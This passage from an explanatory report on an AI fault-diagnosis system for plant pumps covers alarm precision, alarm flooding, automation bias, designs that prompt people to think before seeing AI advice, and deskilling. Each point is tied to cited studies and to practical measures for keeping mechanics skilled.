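The earlier system caught 8 of 10 faults with 28 alarms, so 28.6% of its alarms were right. If the crew answers 28.6% of the alarms at random, it will deal with about 2.3 faults. With the start-up veto, the system caught 7 faults with 15 alarms, so 46.7% were right. A crew that answers 46.7% of those alarms will deal with about 3.3 faults, which is more than before even though the system detects one fewer.

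Too many alarms at once can overwhelm even a crew that trusts them. In the 11 minutes before a 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, two operators faced 275 alarms, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive. A plant can reduce the load by grouping alarms with the same cause and removing any that require no action. Recording the outcome of every alarm will show which rules are mostly wrong.

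### Over-reliance and loss of skill

A system that is usually right creates the opposite danger, that people will accept its wrong answers. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%, so experience helped, but even experts accepted many wrong suggestions. Mechanics may behave differently because they can open the pump and look, but a crew under pressure to restart production may skip that step.

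Explanations alone are not enough to stop people from relying on wrong advice from an AI. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that people relied on it less when the design made them think first, for example by asking for their own decision before showing the AI's. Such designs worked better than adding an explanation, but people liked the most effective ones least. A plant could reserve the extra step for expensive or dangerous repairs.

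Skills can also fade with disuse. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics adopted it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload might explain part of the drop.

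Lost skill also makes the system harder to maintain, because ripple-down rules need someone who can spot a wrong diagnosis, and a learned model needs someone who can label new records. To stay in practice, mechanics could diagnose one pump in ten without seeing the system's answer. The plant could then compare their diagnoses with the system's to see whether either is getting worse.
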